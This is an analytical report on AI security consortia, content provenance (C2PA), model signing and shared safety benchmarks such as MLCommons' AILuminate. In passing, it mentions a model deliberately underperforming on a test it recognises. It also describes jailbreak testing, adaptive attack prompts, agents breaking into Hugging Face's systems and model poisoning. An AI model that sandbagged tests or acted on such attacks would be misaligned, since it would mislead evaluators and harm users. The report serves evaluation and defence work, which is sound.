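In its 2024 charter, CoSAI promised to avoid duplicating the work of other groups, including CSA and the Frontier Model Forum. Less than two years later, it helped found MOSAIC to deal with that problem. On 21 April 2026, the members agreed to work together, and they had announced the agreement by mid-May. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) describes the problem as ten respected bodies giving ten different definitions of AI risk.

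The eight founding members include CoSAI, CSA, NIST and two OWASP projects, the GenAI Security Project and the AI Exchange. MITRE is not a founding member, although several members refer to its ATLAS framework. The group plans to agree on basic definitions and then align existing guidance.

MOSAIC says its members remain fully independent, so it can show that two entries describe the same attack but can't make CoSAI or OWASP rename one of them. Rob van der Veer founded the AI Exchange and led the April meeting. In an email to OWASP's board, *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, he wrote that the worst case was a map of existing initiatives and a few issues to settle, and that in the best case they would achieve "one voice" (van der Veer, 2026).

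The same email asked OWASP to speed up approval of a GitHub repository for MOSAIC, so that no other member would start an alternative. Van der Veer called it "OWASP's window of opportunity". Even a project to reduce duplication can attract rivals, because hosting the shared version brings an organisation influence and publicity.

OWASP's *MOSAIC* repository had no releases by June. In April, the AI Exchange introduced a shared taxonomy that links equivalent terms and controls across the members' documents, but it was still in beta in June. CoSAI has also given OWASP, CSA and the AI Alliance seats on its technical steering committee. Those seats may do more to prevent new duplication, because the three groups can object to an overlapping document before CoSAI publishes it.

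There is a good case for keeping several lists, because their readers need different things. A developer with an hour can read a Top 10. Someone investigating a break-in needs the steps an attacker takes, which ATLAS provides. An auditor needs a list of controls to ask about, and an engineer who runs MCP servers needs details that would distract everyone else. A single document for all of them would probably be too long for the developer and too vague for the engineer.

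The lists could keep separate formats for their different readers and still use the same names and definitions for threats such as prompt injection. MOSAIC's least ambitious outcome, a reliable map between the lists, would solve much of the problem without anyone having to give up a document.

### Could CoSAI's guides become standards?

OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022) set out how a project such as CoSAI can turn its work into a formal standard.

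1. The project's governing board approves a draft, and then votes by a special majority to make it a Project Specification.
2. At least three Statements of Use reach the board, in which organisations state that they have used or implemented the specification.
3. The board votes to nominate it as an OASIS Standard.
4. OASIS Open holds a public review and asks its members for their consent.

CoSAI has kept this route open by requiring contributors to sign an agreement that allows their work to advance through these stages and possibly on to ISO, the international standards body. A Project Specification would also give users some legal protection, because the companies on the board promise not to enforce certain patents against anyone who implements it.

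No CoSAI guide appears to have passed the first step. OASIS Open released the MCP paper as a "white paper", and board approval alone does not make it a specification.

Standardising the MCP paper now might also be a mistake. The maintainers revised the protocol in June and November 2025, so a standard could be out of date before OASIS Open's members finished reviewing it. The risk map is a better candidate because it already has a fixed, machine-readable format, so a tester could check whether a product reads it correctly. CoSAI has more than 40 partners and should easily get three Statements of Use, which would be better evidence of use than anything it has published so far.

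## Which consortium specifications and software are built into products?

Phones, cameras and AI image generators now attach C2PA's record of where a picture, video or sound file came from, so C2PA's work is much more visibly in use than that of CoSAI or the Frontier Model Forum. But the social platforms where people see much of this material often remove or ignore the record. Software for signing AI models can show whether anyone has tampered with them, but it likewise protects only people who check the signature. The Open Secure AI Alliance has collected more than two dozen security tools since July 2026, but individual companies made nearly all of them, and several of the best known are years older than the Alliance.

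### How a Content Credential works

C2PA calls its record a Content Credential. When a news photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports Content Credentials, the process has five steps. C2PA's *Content Credentials* and *FAQs* describe them in more technical terms.

1. *Statements.* The camera writes down facts about the picture, such as which device took it. C2PA calls these statements assertions.
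2. *Hash.* The camera computes a hash of the picture, which changes if anyone alters a single pixel.
3. *Signature.* The camera puts the statements and the hash together and signs them with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the key can produce it.
4. *Certificate.* A certificate shows what kind of product the key belongs to. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities that may issue these certificates.
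5. *Check.* A reader's software computes the hash again, checks the signature and traces the certificate back to an authority on the trust list.

The newspaper will probably edit the photo before printing it. In an example from C2PA's guidance for developers, a picture editor crops a photo and darkens its edges. The editing software makes a new record, which lists both changes and points to the original. Someone with the cropped version can see that the software checked the original's record, but needs the original file to repeat the check.

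C2PA's argument that faking a Content Credential would require breaking today's cryptography holds for secretly changing a signed file, but not for getting a real camera to sign something false. In September 2025 a photographer got Nikon's Z6 III to sign a picture it had not taken, by merging the picture with a new shot in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. Nikon suspended its Content Credentials service and revoked every certificate. *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* (Wondrasek, 2026) reports that Nikon had not restored the service by early 2026.

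A forger could also photograph a fake picture on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks for this by using 3D data to tell a real subject from a flat image. Wondrasek notes that most cameras that sign photos leave out a trusted timestamp, so their records can't prove when the picture was taken.

A valid credential from a camera is good evidence that a certain kind of device signed that exact file, but it doesn't show that the scene was unstaged or that the caption is accurate.

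### Who checks the products that sign

C2PA uses a conformance programme to decide which products can get certificates. It soft-launched the programme in June 2025, according to *Raising the bar for trust*, a post from the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-led group that promotes the standard. Applicants sign a legal agreement and submit documents showing how their product creates and stores keys and resists abuse, according to the Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. Programme staff work through any questions with the applicant. If they accept the product, C2PA adds it to a public list, and an authority on the trust list can issue certificates for it.

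Each certificate shows one of two assurance levels, which indicate how confident a viewer can be that the product signs only what it should. Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach Level 2, the stricter of the two. Some products may also have to supply an attestation, which is a cryptographically signed statement that a device produces about its identity or state and that a remote party can check.

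It is less clear how independent the checking is. Wondrasek describes products on the list as independently verified. But Trust Over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), which summarises a talk about the programme, reports that companies would at first assert their own compliance, because audits are complicated and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. By comparison, the FIDO Alliance, which certifies passwordless login products, requires applicants to pass a conformance test and show that their products work with other companies'. C2PA's staff do review evidence, but reading a company's description of its product is a weaker check than testing the product.

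A Google employee, Sherif Hanna, was also one of three co-chairs of the task force that designed the programme. Hanna co-wrote Google's announcement that its camera app had reached the top level (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*). A result from an outside laboratory would be easier to trust, though Hanna's two roles don't show that Google got easy treatment.

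C2PA can put pressure on companies in a way that the Frontier Model Forum can't. A product that C2PA rejects can't get a certificate from an authority on the trust list, and Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that conforming viewers must use that list to decide whether a signature is valid. C2PA has already used the list to push companies towards the newer and more secure versions of its specification. On 1 January 2026 it stopped adding certificates to an older, interim list, as it had announced, so companies that relied on that list will have to move to the new one as their certificates expire. But losing trusted status does a company little harm if few of its customers look at credentials.

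### Which cameras, phones and generators sign

Support for C2PA Content Credentials has grown slowly and unevenly. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) reports that Leica and Nikon were the first camera makers to add support, in 2022, and that Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024. The products below differ a good deal in what they sign.

| Product | What it signs | Status as of |
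|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 | Every photo from its camera app | September 2025 |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 | Only images that someone made or edited with generative AI | March 2026 |
| Sony's service for photographers | Still photos, but not video | December 2026 |
| Sony PXW-Z300 camcorder | Video | March 2026 |
| OpenAI and Google Gemini generators | AI-generated images and video | March 2026 |
| Meta AI | No C2PA record found; it uses an older kind of label | March 2026 |
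| Apple iPhone 18 Pro | Photos, in Apple's own system, if the user turns it on | September 2026 |

The Galaxy S25 and Pixel 10 both support C2PA, but Samsung and Google use it in nearly opposite ways. Every Pixel 10 photo should have a credential when it leaves the camera app, while a Galaxy S25 photo without one may be an ordinary photo. A reader who doesn't know this could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a missing credential.

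Meta's absence is more surprising because Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. When OpenAI released its Sora video app in 2025, it added credentials to the app's videos but not to those from the version for developers.

Apple's decision to build its own system could matter more than any of these gaps. Its system signs camera sensor data at the moment of capture. Apple (2026) argues that systems based on C2PA attach their records after capture, so a failure anywhere in the chain of edits can go undetected. It also warns that such a record could identify a photographer working in a dangerous place.

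Apple's privacy warning applies less to some C2PA products than to others. The core specification doesn't attribute pictures to people, and Google gives each Pixel photo its own certificate so that outsiders can't link two photos to the same phone. Apple's point about editing is stronger, since something can go wrong in every extra program in the chain.

In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) welcomed Apple's move. Gregory's human rights group, WITNESS, started building its own tools for this about 15 years earlier, when people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. But newsrooms and platforms may now have to support two systems, which would weaken the main advantage of a shared format.

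C2PA's own adoption figure probably measures interest better than it measures working products. In February, when it announced version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA (2026) said that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had "live applications" of Content Credentials. Wondrasek gives the same number for membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative, which an organisation can join without passing any conformance check.

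### What happens after upload

Most people see pictures and videos on social platforms, which usually compress each file and discard its metadata. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora and confirmed that it had a Content Credential naming OpenAI as the issuer. In October they posted the video with default settings on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube.

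All eight platforms removed the credential. Only YouTube showed users a notice, "Altered or synthetic content", and they had to click to open the video's description to see it. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own four of the eight platforms, sat on C2PA's steering committee.

The test used only one video, but the result was the same on every platform. LinkedIn and TikTok had said they would use credentials to label AI video. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, and Snapchat appeared to have no connection with C2PA, so the result doesn't show that every company broke a promise.

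Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, has run larger tests of whether platforms label AI content. In its first audit, also in October 2025, it published 516 posts on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator found that Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

It repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. All the platforms except Instagram had improved.

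| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

These results are consistent with the Washington Post's, because a platform can read a credential, show a label and then remove the credential from the copy it displays. Users then see the label, but they can't inspect the credential or keep it when they download the file.

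Some of the failures occurred because companies did not reliably read one another's records, a problem that a common format is mainly meant to prevent. IPTC, the standards body for news media, reports that Pinterest recognised the C2PA data in OpenAI's images but not in Google's. Meta AI labels its images using a format based on IPTC's own standard. Instagram sometimes recognised that label, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

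C2PA's format has spread fairly well among companies that create records, but much less among those that would have to display them. A social app works just as well without credentials, and keeping them takes engineering effort that brings in little money. C2PA says TikTok joined its steering committee in July 2026, which may mean platforms are growing more interested. But Meta had a seat on that committee when Instagram came last in the audit.

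### What a missing record proves

Missing C2PA data is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. Wondrasek cites a Reuters Institute finding that fewer than 1 percent of news images and videos contain this data, so a reader who distrusted every picture without it would reject nearly all photojournalism.

A missing credential doesn't show that anyone tried to hide something, either. The Decoder found that a Sora video kept its credential when the user clicked the download button but lost it when they right-clicked and chose "Save as". Someone spreading a fake can remove the credential just as easily.

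A record that no longer matches its file is more informative, because it shows that the file changed after it was signed. A forger may have altered the file, or someone may have edited it in an old program that doesn't support C2PA. An intact record that names an AI generator is strong evidence that the file came from that generator, since few people would have a reason to fake such a record.

World Privacy Forum warns that people may still distrust a picture because it lacks a record. This would mostly hurt people with old phones and witnesses who remove the data for their own safety. The risk grows as more cameras sign pictures by default, because unsigned pictures will look more unusual.

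C2PA offers a partial remedy for when a platform removes a picture's original record. The software stores a copy of the record in a database and either adds an invisible watermark to the picture or computes a fingerprint of it that survives compression. A viewer's software can then use the watermark or fingerprint to find the copy. This works only if someone maintains the database and the viewer's software can search it.

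### What the law now requires

The European Union and California have both made some of this compulsory. Neither law names C2PA.

| Who | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI generators (EU) | Mark output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated | 2 August 2026 |
| Makers of AI generators with over a million monthly users (California) | Put hidden origin data in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool to check it | 2 August 2026 |
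| Large online platforms (California) | Show users the origin data, and don't knowingly remove it | 1 January 2027 |
| Makers of cameras and phones (California) | Let users add origin data to what they record | 1 January 2028 |

The European duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December to comply. On that timetable, the duty has only just begun to apply to those older products, so it is too early to expect fines, which can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

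The Act requires marking that is "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible. Wondrasek argues that C2PA satisfies this, but its record disappears when someone right-clicks, so it is hard to call robust. A company would be safer combining a credential with an invisible watermark, as the European Commission's first draft of a voluntary code recommended in December 2025.

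California's AI Transparency Act addresses the problem the Washington Post found. From January 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip origin data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. C2PA's specification is the obvious candidate. The state can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

C2PA could therefore reach the fourth level of uptake, "required", even if no other company adopts it voluntarily. In the United Kingdom, by contrast, the government began a voluntary trial of credentials on its own content in October 2026 (Government Communications' *Content Credentials*).

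### Signing an AI model

Companies often download AI models instead of building their own. A model can consist of dozens of large files, and an attacker who replaces one could change how the model behaves or run harmful code on the company's computers. A signature lets the company check that it received exactly what the publisher released.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another part of the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025.

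1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model.
2. It lists each file's name next to its hash.
3. The publisher signs the list and distributes the signature with the model.
4. The user's software checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the list before loading anything.

Signing one list is simpler than signing every file separately, and it reveals whether someone has added or removed a file. The user must also check who signed the list, because an attacker can replace the whole model and sign the new version with a different key.

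CoSAI's guide to model signing builds on this idea and, according to OASIS Open, describes three stages. An organisation first signs its models so that users can detect changes. It then links signatures so that a company adapting someone else's model can show which version it started from. Finally, it adds signed information that software can check against company policy, for instance to block a model without an approved origin.

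None of these stages shows that a model is safe. If someone poisons the training data before the publisher signs the model, the harmful model will still have a valid signature. The method protects against tampering after signing, which is a narrower problem, but software can check for it with a clear pass or fail result.

There is less public evidence that organisations are adopting model signing than OASIS Open suggested when it said in its announcement that the question was no longer whether they should adopt it but how quickly. Nvidia began signing the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, in March 2025. Hugging Face, a much larger hub, lets publishers sign their uploads with a personal key but does not require it, and its standard software loads unsigned models. Nvidia's catalogue is an example of signing by default, but there is no comparable example of a major hub that makes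 users' software verify signatures by default.

Hugging Face spread a related technology by making it the default. Older model files could run an attacker's code as soon as someone opened them. In 2022 the company introduced Safetensors, a format that stores a model's numbers without any executable code. A year later its main software library began saving models in that format unless the user chose otherwise, so developers got the protection without having to read a security guide. Model signing could spread the same way if popular loading software started to warn about unsigned models, although publishers would first have to sign enough models that users didn't learn to ignore the warning.

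### The Open Secure AI Alliance's tools

Safetensors is also one of the tools that members brought to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026 with roughly two dozen members and no charter. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that membership had grown about fivefold in eight days, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined. They may have stayed out because the Alliance campaigns for open models and they make most of their AI money from closed ones. Their absence leaves the Alliance without the developers of the most capable agents.

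Nvidia largely directed the Open Secure AI Alliance. In *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) called this arrangement "a little troubling" and asked why Nvidia had not used a neutral host from the start. The Linux Foundation (2026) formally announced on 14 September that the Alliance had joined it.

A neutral host should make competitors more willing to contribute, because Nvidia can no longer redirect the project alone. How much has changed in practice depends on who votes on what, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page that month did not show a charter or a list of directors.

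NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists the tools members contributed in August 2026 and credits almost every one to an individual company. SiliconANGLE (2026) names a few more from the launch. Many of the tools were already free for anyone to use.

| Contribution | From | What it does | First public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | HPE | Gives programs identities that other programs can check | By 2018 |
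| Safetensors | Hugging Face | Stores models without executable code | 2022 |
| Cedar | Amazon | Lets companies write rules about who may do what | 2023 |
| NeMo Guardrails | Nvidia | Applies safety rules to a chatbot's inputs and outputs | 2023 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Automates attacks on AI systems to find weaknesses | 2024 |
| Strands Agents | Amazon | Helps developers build and evaluate agents | 2025 |
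| NOOA | Nvidia | Makes agents easier to test and audit | July 2026 |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | Classifies harmful text and images | August 2026 |
| SAFE | Several members | Draft rules for reporting incidents | August 2026 |

With Cedar, a company can write a rule that its customer-service agent may read an order but not delete it. Separate software checks the rule each time the agent tries to act, so an attacker who fools the language model still can't get it to delete the order. PyRIT tests a model by sending it large numbers of hostile prompts and recording which ones work.

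But Amazon released Cedar three years before it joined the Alliance, and Microsoft's PyRIT was more than two years old by then. SPIFFE/SPIRE already belonged to a part of the Linux Foundation, so adding it to the Alliance's list gave nobody new access. SAFE is the only joint work in the table, and it is a draft document rather than software.

Some members are cooperating in pairs, often around Nvidia's products. Okta is developing examples of how agents can connect securely to business applications from inside OpenShell, Nvidia's software for restricting what agents can do. Cisco's DefenseClaw runs on top of OpenShell, and CrowdStrike is adapting one of Nvidia's models for cyber defence. Work like this can make the tools more useful together, but the companies could have done it under ordinary partnerships. It also gives Nvidia's software a central place in a stack that is meant to be neutral.

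Some contributions are already in heavy use. Uber's system for detecting attacks on AI agents monitors more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 devices, according to NVIDIA. That counts as implementation, the second level of uptake, but Uber built the system for itself and would presumably run it without the Alliance. The Alliance's influence would be clearer if it led another member to adopt Uber's tool, or if several companies wrote a common release and agreed to maintain it.

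## What have the shared safety evaluations measured?

MLCommons has graded 15 named chatbots on how often they give harmful answers in English. There is no public sign that a grade has led a company to withhold a release or a customer to refuse a product. In October 2025, MLCommons published a draft test of resistance to jailbreaks, covering 39 systems that it did not name. The finished version it planned for early 2026 has not appeared. The Frontier Model Forum's founding members instead helped pay for outside research, including a virology test that developers now use on their own models.

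Developers used to choose their own safety tests, which made their models hard to compare. In November 2024, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) showed that prominent models lacked coverage on five common safety benchmarks. MLCommons released its shared test, AILuminate, the following month.

### Twelve kinds of harmful answer

AILuminate sends a chatbot one written request at a time and checks whether each answer breaks a written rule. The rules fall into 12 hazard categories (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025).

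| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy, intellectual property |
| Depends on the product | Sexual content, specialised advice |

The rules apply to the chatbot's answer, not the user's request. A chatbot may describe nerve gas but not help someone make it, and it may write a story in which a character urges an accomplice to rob a bank. For medical, legal, financial and election advice, a disclaimer is enough. The people who labelled sample answers were told not to check whether the advice was accurate, so a chatbot could pass with dangerously wrong medical advice if it told the user to see a doctor.

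Three outside suppliers wrote most of the 24,000 prompts. Half form a practice set. MLCommons has made a tenth of that set public and supplies the rest on request. The other half form the official test, with 1,000 prompts for each category. MLCommons keeps these secret so that developers can't train their models on them. But testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers means sending the prompts to the developer, so MLCommons holds some prompts in reserve. It can swap these in to check whether a model does better on the prompts it has already been given.

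Each chatbot gives 12,000 answers, too many for people to read, so a group of language models judges them. MLCommons trained some of these evaluators on answers that human raters had labelled. It doesn't reveal which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer who knew could use the same evaluators as a filter and get a perfect score. The evaluators tend to err by calling safe answers unsafe rather than by missing unsafe ones.

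### From unsafe answers to a grade

To grade a system, MLCommons first divides the percentage of the system's answers that evaluators judge unsafe by the percentage for a reference system. It builds the reference from the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, using the worse of their two scores.

| Grade | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1 percent of all answers |
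| Very Good | No more than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* reports on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Its grade boundaries imply that the reference system gave unsafe answers to about 21.7 percent of the 1,000 prompts on violent crime. A chatbot that gave unsafe answers to 300 of those prompts would have a higher rate, 30 percent.

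1. Its unsafe rate is 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30 percent.
2. Its ratio to the reference is 30 ÷ 21.7 ≈ 1.38.
3. The ratio lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the grade for violent crime is Good.

The chatbot would need to get down to 108 unsafe answers for Very Good, and to one for Excellent.

A chatbot can fail almost a third of the prompts on violent crime and still be rated Good. Its true failure rate is probably lower, because the evaluators flag too many safe answers. They also do this with the reference system, so the ratio of the two failure rates should be more reliable than the raw percentage.

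The reference rate also varies by category. It is about 11 percent for hate and 24 percent for indiscriminate weapons, so a chatbot that gave unsafe answers 20 percent of the time in both would get a Fair for hate and a Good for weapons. The grades are therefore relative to how often small open models give unsafe answers in each category, and don't account for how much damage a bad answer could do.

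MLCommons' results page calls a Good grade a "competitive level of safety", while its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* calls it the minimum acceptable level. The first description fits the formula better. At least two small open models will always get a Good or better, however unsafe they are, because the formula compares every model with them.

### The named results

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives these overall grades for English.

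| Grade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Excellent | None |
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Mistral Large and Ministral 8B with output moderation |
| Fair | Mistral Large and Ministral 8B without output moderation |
| Poor | OLMo 7B |

The most practical result came from the two Mistral models, which were each rated Fair alone and Good with a filter on their answers, so a company could see that leaving out the filter would lower the rating. Google's small Gemma 2 9B did better than GPT-4o, so size mattered less than one might expect. OLMo's Poor rating was unsurprising because MLCommons had included this older model, which had less safety training, to show that the test was hard enough.

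In September 2025 the page still listed the same 15 systems as in December 2024. Developers have since replaced all the leading models on it. MLCommons said in *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* that it had benchmarked 109 models across its tests, but many of those results are anonymous. A draft test in Chinese, for example, lists its 15 systems only by number.

### What a single question misses

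AILuminate tests only a single answer, so it misses conversations that become dangerous gradually. It also leaves out expert attackers who adapt to a particular model. In a side study described by Ghosh and colleagues, the company PRISM Eval built software that revised its prompts for each model, and its success rate rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. A fixed list of questions can't reproduce that. It also can't measure what an AI agent does with its tools, so Hugging Face could have learned nothing from a good grade about the agents that broke into its systems.

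AILuminate also doesn't measure whether answers are useful, so a chatbot that refused every request would give no unsafe answers and get the top grade. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that avoids this problem by also testing whether models answer harmless requests on the same subjects.

Many benchmarks, like Cybench, have become too easy for the best models, a problem known as saturation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that progress is outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it. AILuminate has almost the opposite problem, because even a perfectly safe chatbot would probably miss its top grade, Excellent. To earn that grade, a chatbot can have no more than one answer in 1,000 flagged, and the evaluators often flag safe answers by mistake.

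A large number of prompts can also make a test seem more precise than it is. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models. It found that the benchmarks overlapped heavily, and that about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score on several of them. A shorter test would be easier to repeat for every new model, which would keep the results more current.

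MLCommons has been open about such weaknesses. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the people who built the benchmark's first draft in 2024 listed the ways it could give a false sense of safety, and more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked to fix them for version 1.0. The list became a tool for assessing other benchmarks.

### The jailbreak test

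A chatbot that refuses a harmful request may still answer it if the user applies a jailbreak. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) published version 0.5 of a test for this on 15 October. They gave each system 1,200 practice prompts from AILuminate, then the same prompts altered with known jailbreak methods. They call the drop in the share of safe answers the "resilience gap".

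The share of safe answers fell from 79.9 to 60.1 percent on average. The grade boundaries in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* imply a reference rate of about 15.4 percent unsafe answers, which can be used to convert those averages into grades.

| Prompts | Unsafe answers | Ratio to reference | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20.1% | 1.3 | Good |
| With jailbreaks | 39.9% | 2.6 | Fair |

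All 39 systems scored worse under attack, and none got a grade above Good. Only four kept the grade they had for plain prompts, while 29 fell by one grade and six fell by two, including five that went from Good to Poor. The declines were spread widely across the 12 categories. For indiscriminate weapons, the share of safe answers fell from 79.9 to 56.4 percent.

The general result is convincing because it is so consistent, but the exact figures are not. MLCommons gives the evaluator's error rates as 17.1 percent for calling unsafe answers safe and 29.7 percent for calling safe answers unsafe, and says these are too high for high-stakes decisions. These rates can't apply evenly to every system. If the evaluator wrongly flagged 29.7 percent of all safe answers, even a perfect chatbot would score 29.7 percent unsafe, but the reference system scored about half that. The small sample used to measure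 the errors may have contained unusually difficult answers.

The score also depends on which jailbreaks are used, because it weights them all equally. Goel and colleagues found that a few accounted for most of the effect and the weakest had almost none, so adding more weak ones would make every system look safer.

The researchers chose models from a list of the 100 leading open-weight models and skipped those that did not run smoothly. The test therefore provides little evidence about the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that many people use.

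### Should the results have names?

MLCommons's policy is to remove the names from all its draft results. With an evaluator this unreliable, a named company could lose customers over an error. A public ranking of the weakest systems would also help attackers choose a target before developers had fixed anything. Goel and colleagues said they were describing the attacks privately to the systems' owners, which is the usual practice for software flaws.

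Anonymity may also persuade companies to take part, and some evidence suggests that being named deters them. The French edition of AILuminate names three systems with their grades. MLCommons lists three more, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, that it left out because their providers had forbidden benchmarking or asked for their results to be omitted. Nvidia's withdrawal is awkward because one of its employees is the first author of the AILuminate paper.

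But anonymity also removes most of the pressure to improve. A hospital can read that five systems fell from Good to Poor but can't find out whether it uses one of them. Developers can't advertise a good result and don't have to explain a bad one. The argument about participation is also weaker for this draft than for a test of closed models, because researchers can download and test an open-weight model without the developer's help.

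Evaluators outside the consortia do name the models they test. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported that breaking the safeguards of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 78 reports on named models, including some released in November 2026. Industry partners sometimes accept this practice, since Nvidia and Microsoft helped develop the risk taxonomy that Artificial Analysis launched alongside its index of named models.

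Withholding names is reasonable for a few months while researchers repair a test, but it is harder to defend when the draft is still the latest version after more than a year.

### The versions that have not appeared

MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak test in the first quarter of 2026, and promised a more accurate evaluator and public leaderboards naming the systems. In February, MLCommons (2026) instead published version 0.7, a classification of jailbreaks and a method for building tests from that classification, with the warning "This is not a Benchmark release". In June, MLCommons still listed the jailbreak test as a version 0.5 draft, and there has been no public sign of version 1.0 since.

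The classification may improve the eventual test. Version 0.5 showed how much the score depends on the mix of attacks, and a developer could fairly object to a public grade based on an arbitrary mix. But MLCommons still hasn't given buyers jailbreak grades for named models.

MLCommons's work on AI agents is at an earlier stage. MLCommons (2025) described a summit where it asked 34 organisations to imagine a manager launching an agent in 2026 that could place orders or issue refunds, and to consider what tests that manager would need. It has since released version 0.1 of its draft principles for feedback. In May 2026 it said its working group was still developing the agent reliability standard, so managers who launched such agents this year probably did so without it.

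Princeton University published results sooner. Its *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* compares agents on several measures of reliability. It shows that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model development while reliability improved only a little.

### Paying outsiders to write the tests

The AI Safety Fund has given out about $9.2 million in two rounds. The first paid $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biological safety tests, other dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. The second, in November 2025, paid more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says reviewers chose them from over 100 proposals. Recipients got an average of about $330,000 in the first round and $470,000 in the second, enough for a small research team but not for regular testing of every new model.

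The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The Forum's board consists of people from the companies whose models the grantees may test, so the fund is now less independent than when it started. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent research problems.

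The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed. It tests knowledge of how to fix practical problems in virus research, which people usually learn in a laboratory. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report*, its 322 questions use text and original photographs. SecureBio makes the test available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. A second grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but the annual report said their release was waiting for a review of whether they could help an attacker.

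Developers have tested their own models on the virology questions. OpenAI tested o3 on a set of SecureBio's questions in April 2025, and Anthropic included the test in its report on Claude Opus 4 a month later. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, uses a 279-question version but leaves out the 172 questions that require images, so Beam answered 107. Experts got 21.1 percent of that subset right, and the report places Beam among the highest-performing models.

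Developers have published results from the test in documents about specific products, which is better evidence of use than most consortium outputs have. The results are still hard to compare. Beam's score covers little more than a third of the questions, and each question is worth almost a full percentage point. A developer that runs the test itself also chooses the settings and which results to publish.

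The comparison with experts is also becoming less useful. In SecureBio's own results from April 2025, o3 scored 43.8 percent, about twice the experts' average. Once most leading models outscore the experts, a gain of a few more points is weak evidence that a model has become more dangerous. The test also covers only knowledge, which is not enough for an attack. A model that recognised the test might answer badly on purpose, a possibility Fonseca Rivera and colleagues raise for safety benchmarks in general.

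### What the tests decide

Ghosh and colleagues designed the overall AILuminate grade to help people without technical training answer questions such as "Should I buy this system?" and "Should I release this system?" Goel and colleagues suggest that a company could set a maximum resilience gap and hold back any model that exceeds it. No company is publicly known to have adopted such a limit.

MLCommons can punish companies that misuse its results. It may exclude a developer that tunes a model to the test without making it safer, or one that advertises a grade for a system it has since changed. It can also restrict the use of its trademarks and issue public corrections. These rules protect the value of the grade, but they don't penalize a company for getting a bad grade or for never seeking one.

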